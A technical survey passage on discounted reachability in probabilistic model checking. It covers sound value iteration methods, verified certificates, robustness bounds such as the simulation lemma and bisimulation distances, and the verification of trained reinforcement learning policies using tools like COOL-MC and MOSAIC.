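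Without discounting, the upper test still works because reachability probabilities are the least solution of the Bellman equation. The lower test does not, because the function that assigns 1 to every state also solves the equation and so passes. With γ = 0.9, this function fails the lower test because the failed state would have to satisfy 1 ≤ 0.9.

### Value iteration without discounting

The undiscounted operator is not a contraction. Value iteration from 0 still converges to the undiscounted probabilities, but a small change between rounds no longer implies a small error. For example, the patrol robot is certain to collide eventually, but the first round raises its estimated collision probability only from 0 to 0.0001. A program that stops when changes fall below 0.001 would stop there and report 0.0001 instead of 1.

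Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, show that this affects real tools. They used PRISM and Storm, two widely used probabilistic model checkers, to compute a probability whose exact value is 0.75. With the precision set to 10^−6, both returned 0.7248. With 10^−8, the result was 0.7497. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, stress that the precision setting generally has no formal relation to the final error. They also found wrong results on established benchmarks.

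Interval iteration addresses this by running value iteration twice, once from 0 and once from 1, until the lower and upper values are close enough. But end components can keep the upper values at 1, so the program must first find them all and merge each into a single state, keeping only the actions that lead out of it. For the arm that can wait, this removes the wait action, and the upper value falls to 0.75. Hartmanns and Kaminski point out that merging changes the structure of the MDP and takes extra memory.

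With γ = 0.9, no merging is needed. The upper value for the same arm falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.664 and 0.628, and converges to 0.587. The first three steps use the action wait, which reduces the value by a tenth each time. After that, trying is the better action.

Interval iteration can also be slow, and needed about 300,000 rounds in both tools on Quatmann and Katoen's example. Discounting limits the number of rounds, but it may not help an engineer who uses it only to approximate the plain probability. At γ = 0.99999, the general bound for an error of 10^−6 is about 1.4 million rounds, and the result still differs from the plain probability.

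Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration gets tighter bounds from the same kind of computation. For each undecided state, it computes the probability a of reaching the target within k steps and the probability r of still being undecided after k steps. Let v be the highest true probability of reaching the target from any undecided state. A run from the state with that probability either reaches the target within k steps or may continue from an undecided state whose probability is at most v, so v ≤ a + rv and therefore v ≤ a/(1 − r). Since that state is unknown, the method takes the largest a/(1 − r) over all undecided states as an upper bound on their probabilities, and the smallest as a lower bound. The true probability at each undecided state then lies between a plus r times the lower bound and a plus r times the upper bound.

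In the retry chain, start is the only undecided state. After one step, a = 0.3 and r = 0.6, so both bounds are 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and the method finds the exact answer in one round. With discounting, a = 0.27 and r = 0.54, and the method gives 0.587, also after one round. In larger models, the two bounds differ at first and converge as k grows. In Quatmann and Katoen's experiments, the method was about 20% faster on average than interval iteration.

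The original version of sound value iteration also requires a model without end components. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Křetínský and Weininger, 2024) extends it to MDPs with end components and to two-player games. A 2025 version of the paper describes a chain on which interval iteration needs 682 rounds to reach a precision of 10^−6, while sound value iteration needs one.

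Optimistic value iteration, by Hartmanns and Kaminski, uses the upper test. It runs ordinary value iteration from 0 until the changes are small, then raises the result slightly to get a guess. If the guess passes the test, it is a proven upper bound. Otherwise the algorithm continues iterating with a stricter threshold before the next guess. In one of their examples, the true probability is 0.5 and the initial threshold is 0.05. The first run stops at 0.42, and the guess of 0.47 fails because the update raises it to 0.476. After a few more rounds the lower value is 0.474, and the guess of 0.524 passes because the update lowers it to 0.519.

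Without discounting, a guess is not guaranteed ever to pass, but one did on every benchmark that Hartmanns and Kaminski tried. The method usually took less than 50% longer than ordinary value iteration, which does not guarantee the accuracy of its result. With discounting, a guess is certain to pass eventually. If the latest changes are at most δ and the program raises every value by c, the guess passes as soon as δ ≤ (1 − γ)c, by the same calculation used to repair a nearly valid bound.

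Very large models may not fit in memory, so Brázdil and colleagues compute bounds only for the states that matter to the initial state's value. Their algorithm simulates a run, always choosing an action with the highest upper bound, and then updates the upper and lower bounds backwards along the visited path. It stops when the two bounds for the initial state are close enough, which may happen before it has explored most of the model. Without discounting, it must detect end components during the search, since they could otherwise trap a simulated run and keep the upper bounds of its states at 1. Earlier methods of this kind often used a discount factor to ensure convergence.

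### Certificates and a verified checker

A model checker is a large program that may contain errors, so Chatterjee and colleagues have it produce, with each result, a certificate that a much simpler program can check. For an upper bound on the plain probability, the certificate is a function u that passes the upper test.

A lower bound l also needs a ranking function, which gives each state a whole number or infinity. This number must be at least the state's distance from the target, counted in transitions with non-zero probability, and it must be finite for every non-target state with a positive lower bound. In a Markov chain, this rules out the false claim that the failed state has value 1, because no path leads from that state to the target.

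When the claim concerns the best policy, the distance may only use actions that support the claim, meaning those whose expected value of l after the transition is at least l(s). For example, if the claim is that the arm with the action wait succeeds with probability 0.9, trying gives only 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.84, so only wait supports the claim. Waiting never leads to the target, so the distance is infinite and the checker rejects the certificate. If the claimed probability is 0.7, trying gives 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.72, which supports the claim, so the distance is 1 and the checker accepts the certificate.

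A lower bound on the worst policy's value, by contrast, requires a ranking function that accounts for every action. For the arm, even a lower bound of 0.1 fails because a policy can always choose to wait.

Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and proved their soundness in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They generated the certificate checker from the verified proofs. Their two main methods together solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. The checker usually finished within 30 seconds on models with up to about a million states. During development, the certificates helped uncover errors in the new Storm code. The certificates do not cover the translation from the engineer's model description into an MDP, so a mistake there would go unnoticed.

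The published certificates are for undiscounted probabilities and expected rewards. A discounted version would need only the two one-sided tests, because discounting makes the ranking function unnecessary.

### Rounding errors

The proofs above assume exact arithmetic, whereas most model checkers use floating-point numbers with about 16 significant digits. In value iteration, discounting bounds the resulting error. If rounding changes each value by at most η per iteration, each iteration multiplies the accumulated error by at most γ and adds at most η, so the total never exceeds η/(1 − γ). With η = 10^−16, this bound is 10^−14 at γ = 0.99, but 10^−6 at γ = 1 − 10^−10.

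Even tiny errors can invalidate a certificate, because the tests require an inequality to hold exactly at every state. Chatterjee and colleagues found that ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates for this reason. One remedy is safe rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The bounds then remain valid, but they may converge more slowly or stop before they meet. Another remedy is to move each value only part of the way towards its update, which leaves room for rounding errors. Chatterjee and colleagues' best version of interval iteration combined both remedies, making each new value from 5% of the old value and 95% of the update.

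Discounting allows a simpler repair. A program can compute u with floating-point numbers, measure its largest violation δ with exact fractions, and add δ/(1 − γ) to every value. At γ = 0.99, a violation of 10^−16 raises each value by only 10^−14. Without discounting, raising all the values by c usually raises their updates by c as well, so the violation remains.

The other option is to use exact fractions throughout. The fractions can grow very long, which limits the size of the models this approach can handle. Chatterjee and colleagues nevertheless found policy iteration with exact arithmetic practical. All its certificates were valid, and neither policy iteration nor interval iteration was better on every benchmark.

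### Discounting with an ordinary model checker

A tool that computes plain reachability probabilities can also compute discounted ones if the engineer first modifies the model as described earlier, so that each step outside the target moves to the state *lost* with probability 1 − γ. For a trained policy, the engineer only needs to modify the induced chain. The change adds one state and at most one transition per state and action.

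The user still has to choose the algorithm and its precision carefully. Quatmann and Katoen report that PRISM and Storm used value iteration by default in 2018, and Hartmanns and Kaminski give 10^−6 as the usual threshold. If the program stops when no value changes by more than 10^−6, the error is guaranteed to be at most 99 times that threshold at γ = 0.99 and at most 9,999 times at γ = 0.9999. The user can divide the threshold by this factor or choose a method with guaranteed bounds. Such methods include interval iteration, which Quatmann and Katoen ran in both tools, sound value iteration, which they implemented in Storm, and optimistic value iteration, which is available in the Modest Toolset's model checker mcsta.

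The change also affects what tools do before any numerical work. Tools usually search the transition graph for states that reach the target with probability 0 or 1, since those need no further calculation. After the change, every state outside the target can lead to the lost state, so none has probability 1. For the courier's ramp, the graph search alone gives the answer 1 without discounting, but the discounted value of 0.656 requires numerical work. However, tools no longer have to merge end components.

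Because the modified model is an ordinary finite MDP, Storm can also produce a certificate for it, and the verified checker can confirm the bounds. The engineer should enter γ as an exact fraction such as 99/100. Binary floating-point numbers cannot represent 0.99 exactly, so with a floating-point γ the checker would confirm bounds for a slightly different model.

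## How errors in the model change the value

A model checker calculates values from a model that is itself an estimate. Engineers count how often a gripper slips, or take a failure rate from a data sheet. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar claim that discounting protects the results against errors in such numbers. Their claim rests on three premises: nobody knows the transition probabilities exactly, errors too small to detect should not decide a verdict, and such errors can greatly change plain probabilities but not discounted values.

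### A leak of any size

The patrol robot whose model wrongly rules out collisions is the simplest example. In the model, the robot stays in one state forever, but in reality it moves to the target with probability δ at every step. The undiscounted probability of reaching the target is 0 in the model but 1 in reality for any δ > 0, because the probability that the robot is still in that state after k steps, (1 − δ)^k, tends to 0.

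The discounted value satisfies V = γ(δ + (1 − δ)V), which gives

V = γδ / (1 − γ + γδ).

At γ = 0.99, this is 0.0098 for δ = 0.0001 and 0.00099 for δ = 0.00001, and it approaches 0 as the leak approaches 0.

Testing cannot establish that δ is exactly 0. A robot with δ = 0.0001 gets through 10,000 steps without a collision 37% of the time, and a longer run without a collision only lowers the upper bound that testing can place on δ.

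Most errors change the value less. If the retry arm's chance of success is 0.28 instead of 0.3, and its chance of another try is 0.62 instead of 0.6, the plain probability falls from 0.75 to 0.737. The value jumps only if the real system can leave a set of states that it never leaves in the model. If the model has all the right transitions and only their probabilities are slightly wrong, plain reachability changes continuously, though sometimes steeply. For example, a loop that exits to the goal and to a failure with probability 0.0001 each has a success probability of 0.5. Doubling the probability of exiting to the goal raises this to 0.667.

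Without discounting, the graded truth values in *Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties* would not prevent a small error in the model from causing a large change in the value. A probability is already graded, and such an error can still move it from 0 to 1.

### A bound on the error

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of states. In the leak example it is δ. Let P be the true transition probabilities under some policy and P̂ those in the model, with values V and V̂, and suppose that the next-state distributions differ by at most ε in total variation at every state. Outside the target,

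V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ P(s, s′) · (V(s′) − V̂(s′)) + γ Σ (P(s, s′) − P̂(s, s′)) · V̂(s′).

Let d be the largest gap between V and V̂ at any state. The first sum is an average of gaps, so it is at most d. In the second, the model misplaces at most ε of the probability, among states whose values differ by at most 1, so the sum is at most ε. Hence d ≤ γd + γε, and

d ≤ γε / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 the model's error can therefore grow by a factor of 99. For a leak of 0.0001 the bound is 0.0099, and the actual difference is 0.0098.

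The small remainder arises because the bound charges for a new error at every step, even after the real run and the model's run have already parted. A more careful argument uses a coupling, which is a joint distribution that draws a next state for each of two systems while giving each system its own correct probabilities. Some coupling makes the real system and the model take the same transition with probability at least 1 − ε. If they first part at transition j, at most γ^j of credit is at stake. The worst case is a chance of exactly ε at every step, so the difference is at most

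Σ γ^j · ε(1 − ε)^(j−1) = γε / (1 − γ + γε), summed over j = 1, 2, …

The leak attains this exactly, so no bound that uses only γ and ε can be smaller.

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced to study exploration in reinforcement learning, generalizes this result. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's rewards are correct, the lemma bounds the error in the expected return by γε/(1 − γ)². The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible return. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma with the largest value as a separate factor. A discounted reachability value never exceeds 1, so that factor can be set to 1, which gives a bound of γε/(1 − γ).

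Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the exact maximum error in value for general returns. This maximum, divided by the largest possible return, equals the coupling bound above. Their worst case is also a leak, from a state with reward 1 at every step into a state with reward 0. They interpret the model error as extra discounting, since the leak has the same effect as raising the random clock's chance of ending a run at each step from 1 − γ to 1 − γ(1 − ε).

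Both bounds assume the worst about where errors occur. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the difference in value as a discounted sum of one-step errors along the runs of the real system, so errors in states that the policy never visits don't affect it. In the retry chain, when the real success probability is 0.28 instead of 0.3, the model assigns 0.02 of probability to the goal (worth 1) that should go to another try (worth 0.732 at γ = 0.99). Each attempt therefore lowers the value by 0.0054, and the arm makes 2.56 discounted attempts on average, so the total drop is 0.014. The simple bound is 1.98, which is useless, and the coupling bound is 0.66.

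Since the bounds hold for every policy, they also limit how much the best achievable value can change. However, Lobel and Parr note that a policy that is optimal in the model can fall short of the true optimum by twice the bound, because the model may overestimate the value of that policy and underestimate the value of the best one.

The argument also extends to the discounted µ-calculus. Taking a maximum, a minimum or a complement cannot widen a gap, and each one-step lookahead multiplies it by a discount factor. The bound γε/(1 − γ) therefore holds for every formula whose discount factors are at most γ, which quantifies the robustness claimed by De Alfaro and colleagues.

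### Bisimulation and the distance between states

Engineers also simplify models on purpose. If a factory has two identical retry arms, a model needs only one copy of their common behaviour. The formal basis for this is bisimulation, an equivalence relation in which related states have the same labels and the same total probability of moving into each equivalence class. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them, and a tool can merge bisimilar states without changing any probability it might be asked to compute.

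If the right arm succeeds with probability 0.28 and the left with 0.3, they are not bisimilar, and the definition gives no credit for being close. Desharnais, Gupta and colleagues (1999), in *Metrics for Labeled Markov Systems*, criticise exact equivalence for this sensitivity and replace it with a distance. For a Markov chain with yes/no labels, the discounted bisimilarity distance is

d(s, t) = 1 if s and t have different labels, and otherwise

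d(s, t) = γ · min over couplings ω of Σ ω(u, v) · d(u, v).

Here ω(u, v) is the probability that s moves to u while t moves to v. The minimum is the Kantorovich or Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions. It is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose the only label marks the goal, and both arms share one goal state and one failed state. Under the best coupling, both arms succeed with probability 0.28, both drop the part with probability 0.1, and both try again with probability 0.6. With the remaining probability of 0.02, the left arm succeeds while the right one tries again. Those two states have different labels, so the distance between them is 1. At γ = 0.99 this gives d = 0.99 × (0.02 + 0.6d), so d ≈ 0.049.

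This distance is the minimum discounted reachability value in an MDP whose states are pairs (s, t), whose actions are couplings and whose target is the set of pairs with different labels. It is the minimum because the best coupling keeps the labels of the two runs matching for as long as possible. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) gives the undiscounted counterpart, the smallest probability of ever reaching a pair with different labels.

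Value iteration therefore computes the distance, and *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) proves that the operator for a similar distance is a contraction. However, each round takes a lot of computation. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) solves a rearrangement problem for every action and every pair of states, and a model with 1,000 states has about half a million pairs. Each problem takes on the order of |S|³ log |S| operations in the worst case, according to *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012).

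What this buys is a bound on many properties at once. For every formula φ of the discounted µ-calculus whose discount factors are at most γ,

|φ(s) − φ(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

The proof builds the formula up from its parts. A label can differ only where d is 1. Maximum, minimum, complement, and adding or subtracting a constant preserve the inequality. For a look one step ahead, any coupling ω gives

γ · |Σ ω(u, v) · (φ(u) − φ(v))| ≤ γ · Σ ω(u, v) · d(u, v),

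and with the best coupling the right-hand side is d(s, t) when the labels agree. Fixpoints are limits of repeated application, so they inherit the inequality.

*Algorithms for Game Metrics* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2008) states without proof that no smaller bound covers the whole class. The two arms' reachability values differ by only 0.014, but their values for some other formula differ by nearly 0.049. The distance also improves on the coupling bound of 0.66, because it accounts for where the misplaced probability goes and how soon a run ends.

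An example from the same paper shows why the restriction to a class of formulas matters. Let γ = 0.9. One state has reward 2 and leads to a state with reward 5 forever, while another has reward 2.1 and leads to a state with reward 8 forever. With graded rewards, the distance is the larger of the immediate difference, 0.1, and the discounted later difference, 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. But the discounted averages of the rewards differ by 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.71, slightly more than the distance. Adding the two differences instead of taking the larger gives a distance that bounds discounted sums. The problem cannot arise with yes/no labels, because states with the same label have no immediate difference.

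### The price of robustness

The factor 1/(1 − γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The table gives the simple bound for ε = 0.0001 and the value of a leak of that size.

| γ | Steps until credit halves | Bound | Value of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.100 | 0.091 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 0.99999 | 69,314 | 10.0 | 0.909 |

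A run ends when the leak leads to a collision or when the random clock stops it, whichever happens first. If the clock usually stops the run first, most of the robot's collisions come too late to count, so the value is small. Once γ is high enough for the value to approach the undiscounted probability of 1, discounting no longer limits the leak's effect on the value.

Precise estimates also require many observations. The simple bound guarantees a value to within 0.01 only if ε is at most about 0.0001 when γ = 0.99, and about 0.000001 when γ = 0.9999. Estimating a probability near 0.3 with a standard error of 0.0001 takes about 21 million observations, and a standard error of 0.000001 takes 10,000 times as many.

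A serious objection is that discounting answers a different question rather than making the original answer more reliable. Whether the patrol robot will ever collide depends on whether δ is zero, so any correct answer must be sensitive to small errors in δ. A measure that varies continuously with the model has almost the same value for δ = 0 and for a tiny leak, but the true answers are 0 and 1, so the measure must be wrong by about a half or more in at least one of the two cases.

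No robot patrols for ever, so there is good reason to ignore the distant future. This only weakly supports discounting, because a deadline gives the same protection against model errors. By the coupling argument, an error of ε per step changes the probability of arrival within k steps by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, which is at most kε. Over 1,000 steps, a leak of 0.0001 changes it by 0.095. An engineer who knows how long the mission lasts can therefore get a robust answer about the mission itself without justifying a choice of γ.

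### Detecting fragility

Another option is to keep the undiscounted question and check whether a small change in the model's probabilities could change the answer a lot. Fatmi and colleagues do this for the undiscounted bisimilarity distance, which, like plain reachability, can jump after such a change. They compare a coin that always lands on heads with one that has a tiny chance of tails. The distance between the coins is 0 if that chance is zero and 1 otherwise, so a tool that merged them because a probability was rounded could get a reachability question completely wrong.

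The undiscounted distance can jump even where the reachability probability does not. If a fair coin and a slightly biased one are each tossed forever, both eventually show tails with probability 1. But their undiscounted distance is 1, however small the bias, because their long-run shares of tails differ. With a bias of 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, the discounted distance is 0.0098, the same as the value of the leak.

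Fatmi and colleagues call two states robustly bisimilar if some coupling makes their runs meet in the same state with probability 1. Two identical retry arms are robustly bisimilar because their runs end up together in the shared goal or failed state. Two separate loops with the same label are not, since their runs never meet. The 2025 paper proves that the distance between robustly bisimilar states stays small under small perturbations. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) proves the converse for bisimilar states. It also gives a polynomial-time test for pairs that are not bisimilar, with an example pair whose distance jumps from 0.05 to 1.

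The problem occurs in standard benchmarks. In the 2025 experiments with PRISM, ordinary merging reduced one instance of the brp benchmark from 1,349 states to 10, while robust merging left 711. For an instance of crowds with 111,294 states, ordinary merging left 81 states and took a fifth of a second, while robust merging left 38,770 and took about 49 minutes. In most of the other benchmark families that the program could finish, both methods gave models of the same size. Where the sizes differ, much of the reduction from ordinary merging can depend on the probabilities being exactly right.

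The undiscounted distance was once hard to compute. Van Breugel, Sharma and Worrell had to use a decision procedure for statements about real numbers in *Approximating a Behavioural Pseudometric without Discount for Probabilistic Systems* (2008). Polynomial-time algorithms for Markov chains came later, so computability is now a weaker reason to discount.

### Bounds over a set of models

Instead of one estimated model, an engineer can specify all the models that the evidence allows and calculate the lowest and highest probability among them. An interval MDP gives each transition probability a range. A robust MDP is more general and allows any set of transition functions. For a fixed policy, the lowest discounted value satisfies

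V(s) = γ · min over allowed distributions P of Σ P(s′) · V(s′)

outside the target. With max in place of min, it gives the highest value, which is the one that matters for a failure. The same bounds make sense without discounting, provided the program treats possible end components with care.

Suppose that on each attempt the retry arm succeeds with probability between 0.28 and 0.32, drops the part with probability between 0.08 and 0.12, and otherwise tries again. Its undiscounted probability of eventually succeeding then lies between 0.28/0.40 = 0.70 and 0.32/0.40 = 0.80. These bounds answer the original question without a discount factor.

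After 10,000 steps without a collision, we can say with 95% confidence that the patrol robot's δ is at most 0.0003. For δ between 0 and 0.0003, the discounted value at γ = 0.99 is between 0 and 0.029, and the probability of a collision within 1,000 steps is between 0 and 0.26. The plain probability of ever colliding is 0 if δ is 0 and 1 otherwise. This last result is uninformative but correct, because the test data do not settle whether the robot will ever collide. Only knowledge of the design could settle that, for example knowing that a barrier makes a collision physically impossible.

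The bounds can be too pessimistic if the set ignores links between states. Most algorithms assume rectangularity, meaning that the probabilities for each state and action can take their worst values independently. For example, suppose a drone needs a west wind on the first leg of a flight and an east wind on the second. On both legs, the wind is from the west with the same unknown probability q, between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise from the east. If the winds on the two legs are independent, the drone's chance of success is q(1 − q), which is at least 0.24. A rectangular model can use q = 0.4 on the first leg and q = 0.6 on the second, which gives 0.16.

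In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Pérez (2026) studies discounted rewards when linear inequalities describe the allowed probabilities. Under full rectangularity, where the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently, evaluating a fixed policy takes polynomial time. This is the relevant case for a trained network. For a fixed discount factor γ, policy iteration also finds the best robust policy in polynomial time. The problem becomes harder if the probabilities for different actions in the same state may be linked. The best policy may then have to randomise, and the known algorithm for deciding whether some policy reaches a given value uses polynomial memory but may take exponential time.

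Pérez also shows that the discounted bisimilarity distance between two MDP states is the robust value of a specially constructed robust MDP. Policy iteration for robust MDPs can therefore compute these distances, and in his experiments it was more efficient than repeatedly applying the fixpoint equation.

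## Checking a trained policy when the dynamics are known

If all of a model's transition probabilities are known, an engineer can check a trained policy by calculation, without test runs. If the model has finitely many states, a program can build the induced Markov chain and solve it. A continuous model, such as one that describes a swinging pole by its angle and speed, has infinitely many states, so researchers either group the states into finitely many cells or look for a certificate function that proves a bound.

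### Building the chain from the network

COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained policies with the model checker Storm, builds the chain as follows.

1. Start with the initial state.
2. Feed the state's variables to the network and record the action it picks.
3. Look up the states to which this action can lead, and add these transitions and their probabilities to the chain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new state until no new states appear.
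5. Ask Storm for the probability of reaching the target in the finished chain.

The program stops exploring at states where the outcome is settled, such as the target. For the retry arm that can also wait, a network that picks "try" produces a chain with three states, while a network that picks "wait" produces a chain with only one, because waiting never changes the state.

This procedure evaluates the network once per state and never analyses its weights, so it works with any kind of network. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) applies it to policies computed by a simulated quantum circuit. In Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, the chain has 496 states. Building and checking it took 84 seconds for the quantum policy and 4 seconds for a conventional one, mainly because the circuit takes longer to evaluate.

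The chain also has to include any rule that can change the network's choice before the system acts on it. For example, some controllers have a shield that replaces unsafe actions. A chain built from the network alone would then describe a different controller from the one in use.

### Why the chain can be much smaller than the MDP

In *COOL-MC: Verifying and Explaining RL Policies for Platelet Inventory Management* (2026), the policy orders blood platelets for a regional blood bank. Platelets expire after a few days and demand is random, so the bank can run out or waste stock. The state records the day of the week, the number of units of each age, the pending order and the phase of the day. The policy can order 0 to 30 units each weekday. The researchers trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, using γ = 0.99.

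*COOL-MC: Verifying and Explaining RL Policies for Multi-bridge Network Maintenance* (2026) uses the same algorithm and discount factor for a policy that maintains three bridges over 20 years on a limited budget. Each bridge has a condition from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). Every year, the policy chooses no action, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement for each bridge.

| Model | Property | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Probability |
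|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platelets | Stock runs out within 200 steps | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 0.029 |
| Platelets | Storage is full within 200 steps | 1,684,220 | 5,115 | 0.0105 |
| Bridges | A bridge fails | 156,579 | 27,856 | 0.0355 |
| Bridges | A bridge becomes critical | 156,579 | 13,766 | 0.1191 |

The chain leaves out states that the policy never reaches. Most combinations of platelet ages in the MDP can arise only from orders that this policy never places. The chain also leaves out actions that the policy does not choose. The bridge MDP has up to 63 affordable combinations of actions per state and about 51 million transitions, while the chain for bridge failure has only 227,468 transitions. The chain's size also depends on the property being checked. The chain for critical condition is smaller than the one for failure because exploration stops when a bridge becomes critical.

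The number of states may not fall at all if the policy chooses actions at random and gives every action a positive probability, because the chain then contains every state that any policy could reach before the outcome is settled. This is why Gross's quantum and conventional policies for Freeway both produced 496 states, although they reached the other side with probabilities of 0.621 and 0.7. An engineer can instead verify the version that always takes the most probable action, but the result applies only if the deployed controller also does so.

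Full-model checking shows that some policy for the bridges has a failure probability of 0, so the trained policy's 0.0355 is avoidable. The reward may explain part of the gap. The policy receives a reward for each year that the bridges survive, minus maintenance costs, but the reward for the last transition is 0 whether or not a bridge fails. Training therefore gives the policy no reason to prevent a failure in the final year.

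Exact calculation can also detect differences too small to find by simulation. When the researchers gave the network only a rough, three-level rating of the first bridge, the failure probability changed from 0.03547 to 0.03542. A simulation would need more than ten million runs to reduce its standard error to the size of that difference.

However, the result covers only the model that the program checked. Gross took six networks that complete two taxi jobs with probability 1 and checked them, unchanged, on a model with three jobs. Four again succeeded with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. The first check could not have revealed this, because it stopped at the end of the second job.

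### What discounting would change

These studies compute undiscounted probabilities, sometimes with a deadline. An engineer who wants a discounted value can add the lost state to the finished chain. For a fixed policy, discounting brings little computational benefit, because a simple graph search is enough to make the undiscounted equation's solution unique.

For the platelets, a deadline is easier to interpret than a discounted value. Each day has one step for ordering and one for demand, so 200 steps are 100 days. If the risk of running out were the same at every step, a probability of 0.029 within 200 steps would correspond to a discounted value of about 0.014 at γ = 0.99. That value mixes short and long deadlines, and a blood bank would struggle to relate it to its needs. Discounting matters less for the bridges. Every run ends after about 20 transitions, so the discounted failure value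 lies between 0.029 and 0.035.

The discounted value is more useful for checking the training. Training estimates discounted returns, so an engineer can compute the exact discounted return on the induced chain and compare it with the estimate. A large gap points to a fault in the training or a difference between the simulator and the model.

### What the value network estimates

PPO and many other algorithms train a value network alongside the policy. This network estimates the expected discounted return from a given state. If the only reward is 1 on first arrival at the target, it estimates the discounted reachability value, apart from a possible factor of γ that depends on whether the first step is discounted.

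The model in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) has this type of reward. It describes sepsis treatment with 717 states and 25 combinations of drug doses, and the policy receives a reward of 1 if the patient survives. The exact discounted value is never greater than the survival probability, but a value network only estimates that value, and its estimate can be too high. An output of 0.8 for a new patient therefore does not guarantee that the patient survives with probability at least 0.8. In this model, the survival probability is between 0.633 and 0.8751 under every policy, so an output of 0.9 for the initial state would certainly be wrong if the first transition is discounted.

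Training reduces the value network's average error over the states that the policy visits, but the error at a particular state can still be large. Suppose one run in a thousand passes through a state from which the policy always fails, and the network outputs 0.9 there. If runs last 100 steps, this state makes up one in 100,000 training examples. Its squared error of 0.81 adds about 0.000008 to the average, so correcting it would barely reduce the error that training minimizes.

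The training target for a state is itself an estimate, often the reward plus γ times the network's output for the next state, so an error at one state can spread to others. Training makes approximate updates at sampled states, whereas exact Bellman updates at every state would remove these errors. The policy also changes during training and usually takes some actions at random, so the network's estimate may be for a different policy from the one an engineer deploys.

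Even if a network's output is within 0.001 of its exact Bellman update at every state, it can still be wrong by 0.1 when γ = 0.99. Training measures only an average of these differences over sampled states, and usually estimates the update from one sampled transition.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) notes that some reinforcement learning methods for temporal-logic requirements guarantee only that an optimal policy has the highest possible probability of meeting the requirement. If training returns a suboptimal policy, the guarantee gives no bound on that policy's probability of meeting the requirement, except possibly in finite models.

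An engineer with a finite model can turn the network's output into a proven bound by applying the one-sided tests at every state and correcting any violations. Since this requires the induced chain, solving the chain is usually simpler. In a continuous model, the tests must pass at infinitely many states.

### Dividing a continuous space into cells

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) verifies neural controllers for a pendulum and for a cart that balances a pole. The controller chooses among a few actions, each with a deterministic effect, and the randomness comes from a fault that executes an action twice with probability 0.2. Each state therefore has at most two successors, so for a single starting state a program could build a finite Markov chain and calculate the probability of failure within a few steps. But the pole can start at infinitely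 many angles and speeds, so a program can't repeat this calculation for every starting state.

The MOSAIC algorithm groups the states into boxes, each of which gives a range for every state variable. It first uses branch and bound to determine which actions the network picks in each box. Suppose the network pushes right when a score is positive, and the score in one box is 2x − 0.1, where x is the angle. If x lies between 0 and 0.2, the score lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so the action is undecided and MOSAIC cuts the box in half. For angles between 0.1 and 0.2, the score is at least 0.1, so the network always pushes right. In the other half the action is still undecided, so MOSAIC cuts it again.

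The bounds are usually looser than the true range because the program bounds parts of the network separately. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, bounding the two terms of x − x separately gives a range from −1 to 1, although x − x is always 0. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds.

For each piece of a box where the action is known, and for each possible fault, the program then calculates a new box containing all possible next states. The result is a finite MDP whose states are boxes. Its choices represent the unknown position of the real state within the box, not decisions by the controller, which has already picked its action.

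Every real run corresponds to some sequence of these choices. The highest failure probability in the MDP is therefore an upper bound on the real failure probability for every starting state in the box. For this bound, the program counts a box as a failure if it contains any failure state. A lower bound would use the lowest probability and count only boxes that lie entirely within the failure set. For example, if a controller never fails from one half of a box and fails with probability 0.2 from the other, the bounds for the whole box are 0 and 0.2. Splitting the box into those halves gives the exact probability for each.

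The bounds loosen as the number of steps grows, because each new box can contain states that no real run reaches, and the next step has to account for these states too. Bacci and Parker analysed 7 steps, although the controllers had trained on episodes of up to 1,000. In the standard version of the cart benchmark, a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 7 steps cover 0.14 seconds. The pendulum's MDP had about 160,000 states, or 225,000 after the program split some of the starting boxes to improve their bounds, and took about 50 minutes. The cart's MDP had about 75,000 states and took 30 minutes.

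Such a short horizon is not enough, even with discounting. At γ = 0.99, a failure at step 8 still has a weight of about 0.92, so a proof that no run fails within 7 steps only bounds the discounted failure value at about 0.92.

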